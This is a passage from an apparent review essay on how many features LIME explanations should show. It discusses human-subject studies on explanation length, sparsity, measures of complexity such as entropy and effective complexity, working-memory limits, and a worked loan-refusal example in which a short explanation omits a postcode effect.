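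*Comparables XAI* (2026), a study of house valuation, supports the idea that coefficients are hard for many people to use. Less technical participants struggled with explanations based on linear regression and found them too complex. The study's main alternative showed similar houses and adjusted their prices for the differences.

Some evidence also suggests that showing less can help people catch errors. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports one study in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected mistakes in short texts. Participants received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. Partial explanations, which were meant to make people think the problem through themselves, made them less likely to rely on incorrect suggestions. A short LIME explanation is also incomplete, but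 it may not have the same effect, because a list of six words can look complete.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared explanations of language models' answers that listed one, two or three features. On average, the explanations made it easier to predict the models' answers to altered questions, but three features helped no more than one. Using whole sentences as features helped more than using individual tokens. This suggests that, at least for very short explanations, the choice of interpretable representation can matter more than adding another feature.

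### What changes with a LIME explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied models that people could read directly, whereas LIME fits a surrogate to a model that people can't read. In forward simulation, a participant who did the two-feature arithmetic correctly would get the model's prediction exactly, apart from rounding, but a LIME reader can do the arithmetic correctly and still be wrong because the surrogate may match the complex model poorly.

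The apartment formula also stayed the same throughout the experiment, so people could learn it from one apartment and use it on the next. LIME produces new weights for every input, so practice with one explanation may help little with another.

The short model also lost almost no accuracy, partly because of how the researchers built the two. They fixed the eight-feature model's coefficients for bathrooms and floor area at their two-feature values and fitted only the other six. Fitting all eight together might have explained more than 82% of the variance. Fixing the two coefficients also kept them from shifting, as weights usually do when someone drops correlated features and refits. These choices make the comparison fair, because any difference between the groups must come from how easy the models were to read. But they also mean the study can't show whether easier reading is worth a loss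 of local fidelity.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used heatmaps of varying correctness to predict how a model would classify time series. A moderate loss of correctness made their predictions less accurate, while further losses changed little. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants reached high accuracy. The study varied correctness directly, so it doesn't show how much correctness a shorter explanation would lose.

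Participants in the apartment experiments could always see all eight facts, including the six that the short model ignored. Those six added so little accuracy that people had little to gain from adjusting for them, although nobody told them so. In other settings, people may know something useful that the model doesn't. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found in one experiment that telling people which features an algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, because they could better judge when to depart from its advice. In the apartment experiments, every group with a model could see which features it used, even when the coefficients were hidden. A LIME explanation with K = 2 doesn't provide this information, because a feature missing from the list may still have influenced the prediction.

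The choice of features may also have affected the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that people might have found it strange to see bathrooms and floor area without bedrooms, and that the negative coefficient for total rooms might have looked like a mistake. Data scientists or estate agents might also have responded differently from laypeople.

The test of error detection leaves out the most obvious danger of a short explanation, which is that it may omit the feature responsible for a mistake. The mistake in the test came from the value of a bathroom, and both the two-feature and the eight-feature formulas showed that coefficient, so no participants who could see a formula missed the cause because the list was too short. A LIME explanation that shows six features could leave out the responsible feature if it ranked seventh.

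## Does the best length depend on what the reader has to do?

How much an omitted feature matters depends on why someone is reading the explanation. Suppose an explanation shows only the two strongest of the five features in the earlier example. Someone who wants to predict the model's output loses little, because the other three add little to the fit. Someone who wants to know what would happen without the fourth feature gets no answer. Someone checking whether the model used the fifth feature may wrongly conclude that it didn't.

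In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested people on tasks like these three, using explanations that differed in length, accuracy and stability.

### Three tasks with imaginary aliens

The study was about aliens, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each alien had measurements such as core temperature, antenna length and glow. An "alien researcher" supplied a weight for every measurement, including zeros. The weights described formulas that the team had written itself, so the correct answers were known exactly. There were three tasks:

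- **Prediction (forward simulation):** is this alien healthy or sick, according to the formula?
- **"What if" (counterfactual simulation):** one measurement has changed, so will the alien's risk score go up or down?
- **Forbidden feature:** did a doctor use the alien's glow to make a diagnosis, although a new law prohibits this?

The weights in faithful explanations reproduced the formula's output as closely as possible near the alien being explained. Sparse explanations had only two non-zero weights. Robust explanations had the same weights for every alien, and a fourth kind was both sparse and robust.

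The table compares the faithful and sparse explanations. The mismatch is the share of aliens for which the weights gave the wrong diagnosis or, for the risk score, the average squared error.

| Task | Non-zero weights (faithful) | Non-zero weights (sparse) | Mismatch (faithful) | Mismatch (sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | 9.5 | 2 | 5% | 45% |
| "What if" | 6 | 2 | 3.3 | 23.9 |
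| Prediction | 3.9 | 2 | 7% | 4% |

A shorter explanation was therefore much less accurate in two of the tasks, but not in the prediction task.

Testing every combination of task, formula and explanation on people would have cost too much, so the team began with simulated users. Each was a decision tree that applied at most two tests in a row. It was trained on ten aliens with the correct answers and then used to judge new ones, with numbers rounded to one significant figure. One version could multiply every measurement by its weight and add the results. Another, meant to represent someone with little time or attention, used only the two largest weights.

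The simulations covered 18 combinations of task, formula and type of user, and ten of them showed clear differences between explanations. Nofshin and colleagues tested four of these ten on people, one for each task plus the prediction task under time pressure. They recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each person did one task with one kind of explanation, and the median group size was 10. Participants studied ten aliens with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy, and then judged 30 new aliens.

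Each task came with a different formula, so the human results can't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the formula. In the simulations, which crossed every task with every formula, the formula mattered a lot. For example, two weights were enough to describe the formula that people later saw in the prediction task, so with that formula sparse explanations were also good at revealing a forbidden feature.

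### Did the doctor use a forbidden feature?

Faithful explanations worked clearly better on this task than each alternative (p < 0.01). The doctor's formula often gave glow a small weight, such as 0.05, and the full list of weights showed it. The sparse explanations kept the two largest weights and set the rest to zero, so they could show a weight of zero for glow even when the doctor had used it. One participant noticed this problem in the training examples and wrote that the alien researcher "seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples".

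A LIME explanation would leave glow out. This is less misleading than showing a zero, although a reader could easily take the omission to mean the same thing.

Removing the limit on features wouldn't solve the problem in LIME, however. Nine participants wrote that they would check whether the weight for glow was zero, which is a good strategy when the weights are exact. LIME's weights vary with the random samples, so even an unused feature usually gets a weight slightly above or below zero. Someone checking for a forbidden feature would need to know whether its weight is clearly different from zero. The software could report this for that feature and still keep the rest of the list short.

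### What if one measurement changed?

Robust explanations did best in this task, for a reason that has little to do with length. In the formula for the risk score, each measurement x contributed

w·x + 5·sin(20x)

The first term is a steady trend and the second adds small, rapid ripples. For core temperature, w was 20, so the slope at any point is 20 + 100·cos(20x), which ranges from −80 to 120. A faithful explanation describes this local slope, so its sign can be wrong for predicting the effect of a large change. In one example, core temperature fell by 15 units. The trend lowered the score by 300 points, while the ripples could change it by at most 10. The robust explanation showed the trend, so it gave the right answer.

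In LIME, the corresponding setting is the neighbourhood size, not the feature budget K. A wider neighbourhood would average out the ripples, while adding features to a very local explanation would only add more misleading slopes.

Length can still matter for "what if" questions. If each of six measurements is equally likely to change, an explanation with two weights covers only a third of the questions. Among the better-scoring half of participants, the robust explanations beat the ones that were both sparse and robust (p = 0.01). But this comparison didn't test length alone, because the longer explanation used the exact trend, while the researchers picked the shorter one from a set of random guesses.

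The evidence was also weaker when all participants were included, with robust explanations clearly beating only the sparse ones. Some participants who saw robust explanations did well by working out rules from the training examples instead of using the explanations. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changed may have been easier to ignore.

### Predicting the output, with and without a clock

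Without time pressure, people predicted the output about as well with sparse explanations as with faithful ones. The study had roughly ten people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The sparse explanations also had an unusual advantage, because the formula needed only two non-zero weights for each alien and they were therefore already faithful. To make longer explanations, the researchers added weights that gave participants no useful information about the formula. In one case, the sparse weights were 0, −1, 0 and 0.5, and the "faithful" weights were 0, −1, 0.6 and 0.5.

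The comparison therefore shows how well people cope with unnecessary numbers, but not whether a shorter explanation is worth a loss of accuracy, which LIME users usually have to decide.

In the timed version, the screen showed a countdown and a suggested time for each alien, such as 13 seconds. The simulations had predicted that sparse explanations would do best, but their design almost guaranteed this because the simulated user with limited attention used only the two largest weights. In the example above, that user would use −1 and the filler weight of 0.6, and miss the real weight of 0.5.

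Among all participants, the advantage of sparse explanations under time pressure wasn't statistically significant. It was significant in the better-scoring half (p < 0.01).

Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure might explain why earlier studies disagree about whether short explanations make a model easier to predict. This is plausible, but other things can make the arithmetic hard too. In the apartment-price experiments, people under no time pressure predicted a two-feature model much better than an eight-feature one.

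### Can we trust the better half?

The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Only 7 held among all participants, compared with 13 in the better-scoring half of each group. None went clearly in the opposite direction.

There is a reasonable case for looking at only the better-scoring half of participants. Some people seemed to have worked out how to use the explanations, while others were close to guessing. In one test, scores clustered near 30 out of 30 and near 15. If we want to know what information an explanation provides to someone who understands it, including people who were guessing mostly adds noise.

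However, the researchers selected these people by their scores on the same 30 questions they used to compare the explanations, which makes chance differences look more convincing. Suppose two groups of ten have equal ability and we keep the top five from each. The chance that all five from the first group outscore all five from the second is about 1.6%, ignoring ties. A test that treats the two sets of five as ordinary samples would put that chance at 0.4%.

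Selecting the top half of every group also hides how many people could use each explanation. If nine people out of ten understand one explanation and only five understand another, the top halves may score equally well. Participants wrote down their strategies before the test, so the researchers could have compared people with sensible strategies without selecting them by score. They found that helpful explanations led more people to a sensible strategy, which suggests that the results for all participants are a better guide to which explanation to offer the public.

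The choice of test questions may have exaggerated the differences too. Ten of the 30 questions were ones that the simulated user had answered correctly with the explanation that the team expected to be best. The other 20 were meant as a safeguard. The simulated user did equally well with each explanation on ten of them, and failed even with the expected best one on the other ten. This is a sensible way to check whether an effect exists, but the effect could be smaller on typical questions.

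The result for forbidden features is the strongest, because it held among all participants and has an obvious cause. The evidence that short explanations are better under time pressure is much weaker.

### When a short extract isn't enough

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, varied the length of rationales rather than lists of weights. A rationale is an extract from a text that is meant to be enough for a model to classify it. The researchers built a model that could produce rationales of any chosen length and had it extract between 10% and 50% of the words in 100 film reviews. Crowd workers saw only the extract and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, other workers saw randomly chosen passages of the same total length.

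With text limited to 10% of the review, people were right 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% with random text. Longer rationales did better than random text, judging by F1 scores for negative reviews. F1 combines how many negative reviews people found with how often they were right when they chose "negative".

| Share of the review shown | Model's rationale | Random text |
|---|---|---|
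| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Accuracy began to level off at around 40% of the text, although earlier work on the same dataset had mostly used 10% to 30%. Very short extracts can lose context. For example, an extract might include "life-affirming" but leave out the "not" before it.

For a 200-word review, even the 10% rationale would have 20 words, more than three times the length of a six-word LIME explanation. But LIME doesn't necessarily need to highlight 80 words, because its readers can usually see the whole text and don't have to get the review's meaning from the highlighted words alone. Shen and colleagues also used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so people could do well by understanding the review without learning anything about the model.

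### More concepts took longer without improving predictions

Some image explanations add up weights for recognisable concepts. A model's prediction of "bedroom", for example, might get +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that existing methods use hundreds of concepts or more. They tested how many concepts people can use.

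The study had 125 participants. Some saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were present in each image. The computer added up the weights and showed a score for each of four possible classes. Another group saw example images for each class instead.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
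| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | Not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Going from 8 to 32 concepts nearly tripled the time but didn't improve predictions. The computer did all the arithmetic, so the extra work was checking the image for each concept. The researchers used only images for which the correct concepts would have led to the model's prediction, so mistakes in recognising concepts were the main obstacle.

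LIME explanations don't have this problem, because the software already identifies which words or patches are present. The result is still relevant to their length, because it shows that readers take longer with each extra item even when the computer handles the weights.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people which length they preferred, after showing them how often explanations of each length matched the model's prediction. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. They conclude that 32 is an upper bound, but this rests mainly on preferences, because nobody had to use an explanation with more than 32 concepts. On performance alone, 8 would be the best of the three lengths tested.

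### Learning how a whole system works

A reader who wants to understand a system in general may benefit from much more detail. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. They distinguished between soundness, which is how truthful each part of an explanation is, and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers.

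The recommender used 100 decision trees to pick songs. The soundest explanations described these trees, while the least sound ones described a much simpler substitute that used only one feature. More complete explanations covered more parts of the system, such as how certain its predictions were and which listeners it had compared the participant to.

Kulesza and colleagues scored people's understanding by subtracting their incorrect statements about the system from their correct ones. People with explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete got three of the top four scores, and most people with medium explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and a medium level of detail to work best. They concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but that very low soundness made explanations more mentally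 demanding and less trusted.

This result is only suggestive because each group had about four people. The scoring may also favour fuller explanations, because they give people more correct facts to repeat.

The distinction between completeness and soundness is still useful for LIME. Lowering K makes an explanation less complete. If features are correlated, it can also make the explanation less sound, because refitting distorts the remaining weights.

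More detail isn't always harder to process. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from an AI system. The system first gave only a diagnosis. It then added probabilities, the tumour's location and, finally, areas of high and low confidence. Mental demand didn't change significantly. Compared with the diagnosis alone, stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale when the system added the location (p = 0.015), but not significantly higher at the most detailed level.

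This is weak evidence that detail causes stress. Everyone saw the four levels in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the answers. The result would also not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the study's six comparisons. Finally, each level added a new kind of information instead of just making a list longer.

How the detail is presented may also matter. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who saw a detailed explanation all at once didn't consistently critique the system better than people who saw a summary. When people could open the details step by step, they took in much more information and reported about the same mental effort as those with summaries. Participants found summaries more comfortable, but their comfort didn't reliably indicate whether an explanation contained enough information.

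### When explanations don't help at all

Choosing a better length can help only if people can learn something from the explanation. With text classifiers, they often seem to learn nothing from it.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods, including LIME with K = 5, on students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, students saw examples of a model's predictions and tried to predict its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and tried again. They saw no explanations for the test inputs, because LIME's output would have given away the answer. In a second test, they saw explanations of inputs and predicted the model's output for altered versions of those inputs.

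Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on a table of people's incomes and personal details (p = 0.014), from an average baseline of 70.7%. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by only 1.0 point (p = 0.83), from a baseline of 62.7%. None of the other four methods clearly improved accuracy on the reviews either.

The study doesn't rule out a useful effect on text, since the 95% confidence interval for LIME runs from about −9 to +11 points. The positive result for tables is also uncertain, because it was the only significant one among ten combinations of method and data type, some of which had as few as three or four participants.

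If the difference between text and tables is real, one likely reason is that every row in a table has the same columns. Someone who learns how a model uses education in one case can apply that to the next case. The five important words in one film review may not appear in the next, and a list of ten would have much the same problem.

People may also be unable to use an explanation as well as a model can, even when it contains enough information for the task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a machine-learning model to do the prediction task on tabular data. With LIME explanations, it reached at least 94% accuracy, compared with about 82% for the people in Hase and Bansal's study. The comparison favors the model, which received an explanation for each test input.

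In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people a better chance to learn. Their 173 participants tried to predict whether a model would label hotel reviews genuine or fake. During training, they could edit a review and immediately see how the model's prediction and the highlighted words changed. They also did one test review after every two training reviews, so they had less time to forget what they had learned.

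Explanations still didn't significantly improve people's predictions. For BERT, a neural language model, average accuracy was 57.1% without explanations and 56.4% with LIME, where guessing would give 50%. For a simple linear model, accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% when people saw the model's own weights. These weights described the model exactly, so a poor surrogate can't explain the lack of improvement.

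The explanations were more useful when people had to edit reviews instead, to make the model less confident in its original prediction. The most successful participants saw weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT across thousands of reviews, and its 20 strongest words for each label. In the test phase, without these aids, they reversed BERT's prediction for 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had explanations and 7.7% for people who had trained with LIME.

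The 40 cue words were far more than a typical LIME explanation shows, but the same words applied to every review, so people could reuse them. We can't tell from the study whether showing more words helped.

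## Is the number of features a good measure of simplicity?

LIME's measure of complexity, Ω(g), is the number of non-zero weights. By this measure, a list of 40 cue words like the one in the hotel-review study is more complex than any list of six, and all lists of six are equally simple.

Ribeiro and colleagues call Ω a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability", so they don't claim that it captures how easy an explanation is to read. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) notes that, in practice, researchers often use the count for that purpose. Such counts also can't be compared across different kinds of models, because reading four weights doesn't take the same amount of work as reading a tree with four nodes.

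Even within one kind of model, a count can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring a decision tree's complexity by its depth. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study in which AI agents tried to recover hidden decision rules, used trees whose branches ended in randomly chosen answers. Some splits led to the same answer on both sides, so a nominally three-level tree could depend on a single field.

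### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. Each explanation was a set of rules. One rule, for example, might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the diner is grumpy. The diners were aliens, as in Nofshin and colleagues' later study, and a parallel version of the experiment used medicines instead of meals.

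The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied four things:

- the number of lines (2, 5 or 10);
- the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5);
- the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), meaning combinations of conditions that the rules used repeatedly;
- the number of times each input condition appeared (2 to 5).

They also varied whether the explanations defined each new concept once and then referred to it by name, or wrote it out in full every time.

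Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367, excluding the others mostly because they failed the practice questions. Participants had to choose a recommendation that fit the rules, check a given recommendation, or decide whether a changed observation would change the answer. The table shows how each change affected response time for correct answers and how difficult participants rated the explanation on a five-point scale.

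| Change | Extra seconds (meals) | Extra seconds (medicines) | Extra difficulty (meals, medicines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| One more output term | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.25, 0.18 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −7.9 | −13.0 | −0.12, −0.23 |
| One more repetition | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.07, 0.06 |

A new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. New concepts had a significant effect on time in both versions, but repetition did not in either. The article's text reports significant effects of length on time only for meals, but the significant p-values are for medicines, so someone probably swapped the labels.

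None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but complexity could still be harmful. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who couldn't do the practice questions, so extra difficulty would mostly make participants slower. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower.

The comparison between lines and concepts is slightly uneven, because readers could skip lines that didn't apply but had to use every new concept to answer the questions about them. Someone adding up LIME's weights can't skip any either, so an extra feature may add more work for the reader than an extra line did here.

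Lage and colleagues expected named concepts to save time, but found that they slowed people down. They suggest that the names may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people lost time looking in two places instead of one. Replacing three table columns with a single item called "financial stability" lowers K, but may slow down a reader who has to look up what the item means.

### Five words, five patches, five table values

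An explanation with K = 5 can contain five words, five image patches or five ranges of table values, and these take different amounts of effort to understand.

A word is quick to read, but one listed word may stand for several occurrences in the text. An image patch shows its position and content, but the reader has to guess whether its shape, colour or texture mattered. To understand a table feature such as "exploitation between 0.33 and 0.71", the reader has to know what the column measures and whether that range is high or low.

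The size of the units matters too. If LIME divides a photograph into 11 equal patches, two of them cover 18% of the picture. If it uses 50 patches, two cover only 4%.

Whoever defines the units can therefore lower K without changing the model. Suppose a model adds up six facts about a loan applicant, with these effects on the probability of approval, in percentage points:

| Column | Effect | Group | Group's effect |
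|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | +12 | Finances | +30 |
| Savings | +10 | Finances | +30 |
| Bonus | +8 | Finances | +30 |
| Card debt | −20 | Credit record | −5 |
| Length of credit history | +18 | Credit record | −5 |
| Recent applications | −3 | Credit record | −5 |

An explanation that uses individual columns needs K = 6. If LIME switches each group of columns on or off as a whole, K = 2 is enough, although the model is just as complicated. Both explanations reach an R² of 1 on their own samples. However, the grouped explanation makes the credit record look almost irrelevant, even though card debt alone lowers the probability by 20 points.

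Merging columns is reasonable if they change together, as correlated columns often do. The shorter list is then enough for the questions readers are likely to ask. But an applicant who wants to know whether paying off a credit card would help needs the longer one.

A higher R² doesn't necessarily mean that the units are better. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, used LIME to explain how a decision tree identified which of 12 copyists had written part of a medieval Bible. With the ten original columns, LIME ranked the features that the tree used highest and got their signs right, but the average R² over 50 runs was only 0.13. They then replaced the values in three randomly chosen columns with an impossible value. LIME got some of the signs wrong, yet R² rose to 0.39. When the columns were divided into ranges, R² was 0.09, but the explanation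 agreed with the tree's rules better than the one built on the damaged columns.

### How evenly the weights are spread

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure complexity with entropy instead of a count. They first turn each weight into a share of the total, ignoring signs:

pᵢ = |wᵢ| / Σ|wⱼ|

The complexity of the explanation is then

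H = −Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ)

H is zero if one feature has all the weight, and reaches its maximum, ln(K), if all K features have equal weights. Raising e to the power H converts it back into a number of features, namely how many equally weighted features would have the same entropy. Here are three explanations with K = 5, with weights in percentage points:

| Weights | H | Equivalent number of equal features |
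|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 1.61 | 5.0 |
| 30, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| 60, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.59 | 1.8 |

All three have the same K, so by that measure they are equally simple, while entropy captures that the last one is mostly about a single feature. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly argues for using entropy because even a short list of top features should have distinct scores to be easy to understand.

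I'm less sure that entropy tracks what readers find difficult.

 

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such measures, warns that entropy may not match how people think about complexity. For example, the first row of the table has the highest entropy, but a reader can remember it as "five words, 14 points each", while the other two lists contain more numbers to remember.

Dividing entropy by its maximum creates another problem, because the length of the list no longer affects the score. Five equal weights and fifty equal weights both score 1. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, normalises entropy this way to compare documents with different numbers of feature groups. It also reports the share of groups whose weight exceeds a threshold, which is closer to an ordinary count.

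### How many features the prediction needs

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose a measure called effective complexity. It ranks the features by weight, holds the top k at their original values, and lets the others vary. The effective complexity k* is the smallest k for which the output stays close enough to the original prediction:

k* = min { k : E[ ℓ(y*, f) | top k features fixed ] < ε }

Here y* is the original prediction, f is the model's output as the other features vary, ℓ measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest average difference allowed. When ℓ is the squared difference, the quantity inside the brackets is much like the relevance error that Koriche and colleagues measured.

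For a model that adds up the five weights from the earlier example (30, 20, 10, 5 and 5 points), k* is 3 if each omitted feature is present half the time and the typical error must stay below 10 points. Under the same conditions, k* is 15 for a model with 20 features worth 3.5 points each, although the weights add up to 70 points in both models.

K is the number of features someone chose to show, while k* is the number needed to determine the prediction. Because k* is computed from the complex model's outputs, it accounts for interactions that a linear surrogate misses. But it depends on the ranking, so an explanation that ranks an important feature too low will make the model look more complex than it is. It also doesn't measure reading effort, since an explanation with 15 familiar words can have the same k* as one with 15 obscure laboratory values.

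### Visual and arithmetic load

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to measure reading effort directly. They studied explanations that show each feature either as a bar, which gives its weight, or as a graph of how the prediction changes with the feature's value. A curved graph counts as one visual chunk plus another for every point where it changes direction. The total load is

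load ∝ C + α·S + β·B

where C is the number of chunks in all the curved graphs, S is the number of straight-line graphs and B is the number of bars.

To estimate α and β, the researchers timed 305 people as each studied and memorised one of 27 explanations. They report α = 1.83 and β = 0.686, but the value of β seems to be a mistake. Their regression coefficients are 0.039 for a chunk of a curve, 0.071 for a straight-line graph and 0.048 for a bar, so a bar is about 1.2 times as demanding as a chunk. The published 0.686 is close to the bar coefficient divided by the straight-line graph coefficient.

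A curve with three changes of direction takes as much effort to read as about six bars by the published value, or about three bars by the coefficients. Either way, it counts as one feature in K. These estimates are rough because the regression explained only 34% of the variation in log reading time, even with age and recall accuracy included.

In a second study, 398 people used explanations of a house-price model. Those who saw only bars read their explanation faster and remembered it better than those who saw a full set of curves. But they made the largest errors when asked how a change in one feature would affect the price, even though they could look at the explanation while answering. Some participants said the bars required too much arithmetic, whereas people with a curve could read the answer from it.

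Counting operations captures some of this. Adding K on-off weights to a constant takes K additions. If the features are numbers, as in the apartment experiments, the reader also needs K multiplications, so the two-feature apartment formula took four operations and the eight-feature formula took 16. LIME's words, patches and table ranges need no multiplication, so a LIME list may be easier to use than results about numerical formulas of the same length suggest.

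### Seven, or four?

People often justify a limit on the number of features by citing working memory. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that someone who reads a table row with 500 columns soon exceeds the "7±2 limit of working memory". They are surely right that 500 columns are too many, but the memory experiments behind that limit don't give a maximum length for a list on a screen.

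The number seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviewed several kinds of experiment. In the memory experiments, people heard a list at one item per second and then repeated it back. They could recall about nine binary digits, but only about five one-syllable English words. In the judgement experiments, people had to identify tones played one at a time, and could reliably distinguish about six pitches. Miller argued that these were different limits, and suspected that the recurring seven was only a coincidence.

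He also found that memory depended on the number of familiar units, or chunks, and hardly at all on how much information each contained. The psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to recode groups of binary digits as single numbers, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits. So even if a reader memorised an explanation, the limit on the number of features would depend on how the reader grouped them.

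According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, a later review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit lower, at about four items, give or take one, when people got little help from grouping or long-term memory. For visual memory, *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* gives a typical capacity of three or four objects, and fewer if the objects are complex. The limit is still debated, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one.

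Whichever number is right, a LIME explanation normally stays on the screen, so someone adding up its weights only has to remember the running total and perhaps the next weight, whether the list has six features or twenty. They can look back at the rest or write down the total. A longer list takes more time and gives them more chances to make a mistake, but the task doesn't suddenly become harder at the fifth or the eighth feature.

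Memory matters more when people have to use an explanation they can no longer see, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test. One of Abdul and colleagues' participants found the charts easy "when I was looking at them" but very hard to remember. Even then, it isn't clear whether a word, its sign and its weight count as one chunk or three. Lage and colleagues also cite Miller's work, but conclude that only experiments with explanations can show how sparse an explanation should be.

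### Remove details or group them?

The two ways to shorten an explanation without changing the model are to leave details out and to combine them, and K doesn't distinguish between them. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) compared the two in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*.

Participants learned rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new specimens without explanations. The full explanation listed every condition in the rule. A second version grouped values that led to the same conclusion, so a flower's habitat became "water or mud". A third removed conditions that didn't help tell the specimens apart, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. A fourth both grouped values and removed unhelpful conditions.

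Grouping improved accuracy compared with the full explanation, both on its own (p = 0.009) and combined with removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw the combined version answered faster than those who saw the full explanation (p = 0.018) or grouping alone (p = 0.017).

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that grouping helps people understand and that removal saves effort. The evidence for the second claim is indirect, because adding removal to grouping saved time but removal alone wasn't significantly faster than the full explanation. The removal-only group had just 15 people, compared with 19, 19 and 44 in the other groups, so the study could easily have missed an effect of removal alone. The evidence on accuracy is also fragile, because the overall test only just reached significance (p = 0.049) and neither pairwise result would remain significant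 after a Bonferroni correction for all six possible comparisons.

The removed details were also safer to omit than the features LIME drops. Spiky leaves were part of the rule, but every flower in this test had them, so leaving them out couldn't cause a mistake. LIME's limit on the number of features, however, can remove features that vary and affect the output.

Grouping may therefore be a better way to shorten some LIME explanations, as long as the combined features affect the prediction in the same direction. "Water or mud" is a useful group because both habitats have the same effect on the classification, whereas card debt and length of credit history in the loan example do not. People in this study also didn't have to learn new names for the groups, which may have helped, since named concepts slowed down Lage and colleagues' participants.

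## Who should set the feature budget?

A lender that explains its refusals with LIME has to choose how many features to show (K), and the choice affects people who had no say in it. The refused applicant, the loan officer and the model's auditor may all receive the same explanation, although they need different things from it.

### One refusal at two lengths

Suppose that a model scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and the lender refuses any application that scores below 50. One applicant scores 45. The model uses eight features, and a surrogate fitted with all of them starts at 82 points and adds these effects:

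| Rank | Feature | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt compared with income | −18 |
| 2 | Missed payments | −15 |
| 3 | Income | +12 |
| 4 | Length of credit history | −10 |
| 5 | Savings | +8 |
| 6 | Postcode | −7 |
| 7 | Time in current job | −4 |
| 8 | Recent credit applications | −3 |

For simplicity, suppose also that the columns are independent, that each feature keeps the applicant's value in half of the samples, that all samples have equal weight, and that the full surrogate has an R² of 0.90. The four largest effects then account for 85% of the linear fit, so the R² with K = 4 is 0.77. The shorter surrogate gives the applicant 48 points instead of 45 because its constant includes only the average effect of the four missing features.

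This reasonable-looking short explanation leaves out the postcode. Without the postcode's 7 points, the applicant would have scored 52 and got the loan.

| Reader | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Three financial reasons for the refusal and one point in their favour | Also a postcode effect of −7, when they were only 5 points short |
| Loan officer | The main facts to check | All eight facts, with twice as much to read |
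| Auditor | No answer about postcode | A postcode effect of −7 for this applicant |

The three reasons that the applicant sees with K = 4 are accurate, and removing any one of them would have lifted the score above 50. They are useful to someone who plans to apply again next year, but someone who suspects that the lender marks down their neighbourhood can't use them to find out.

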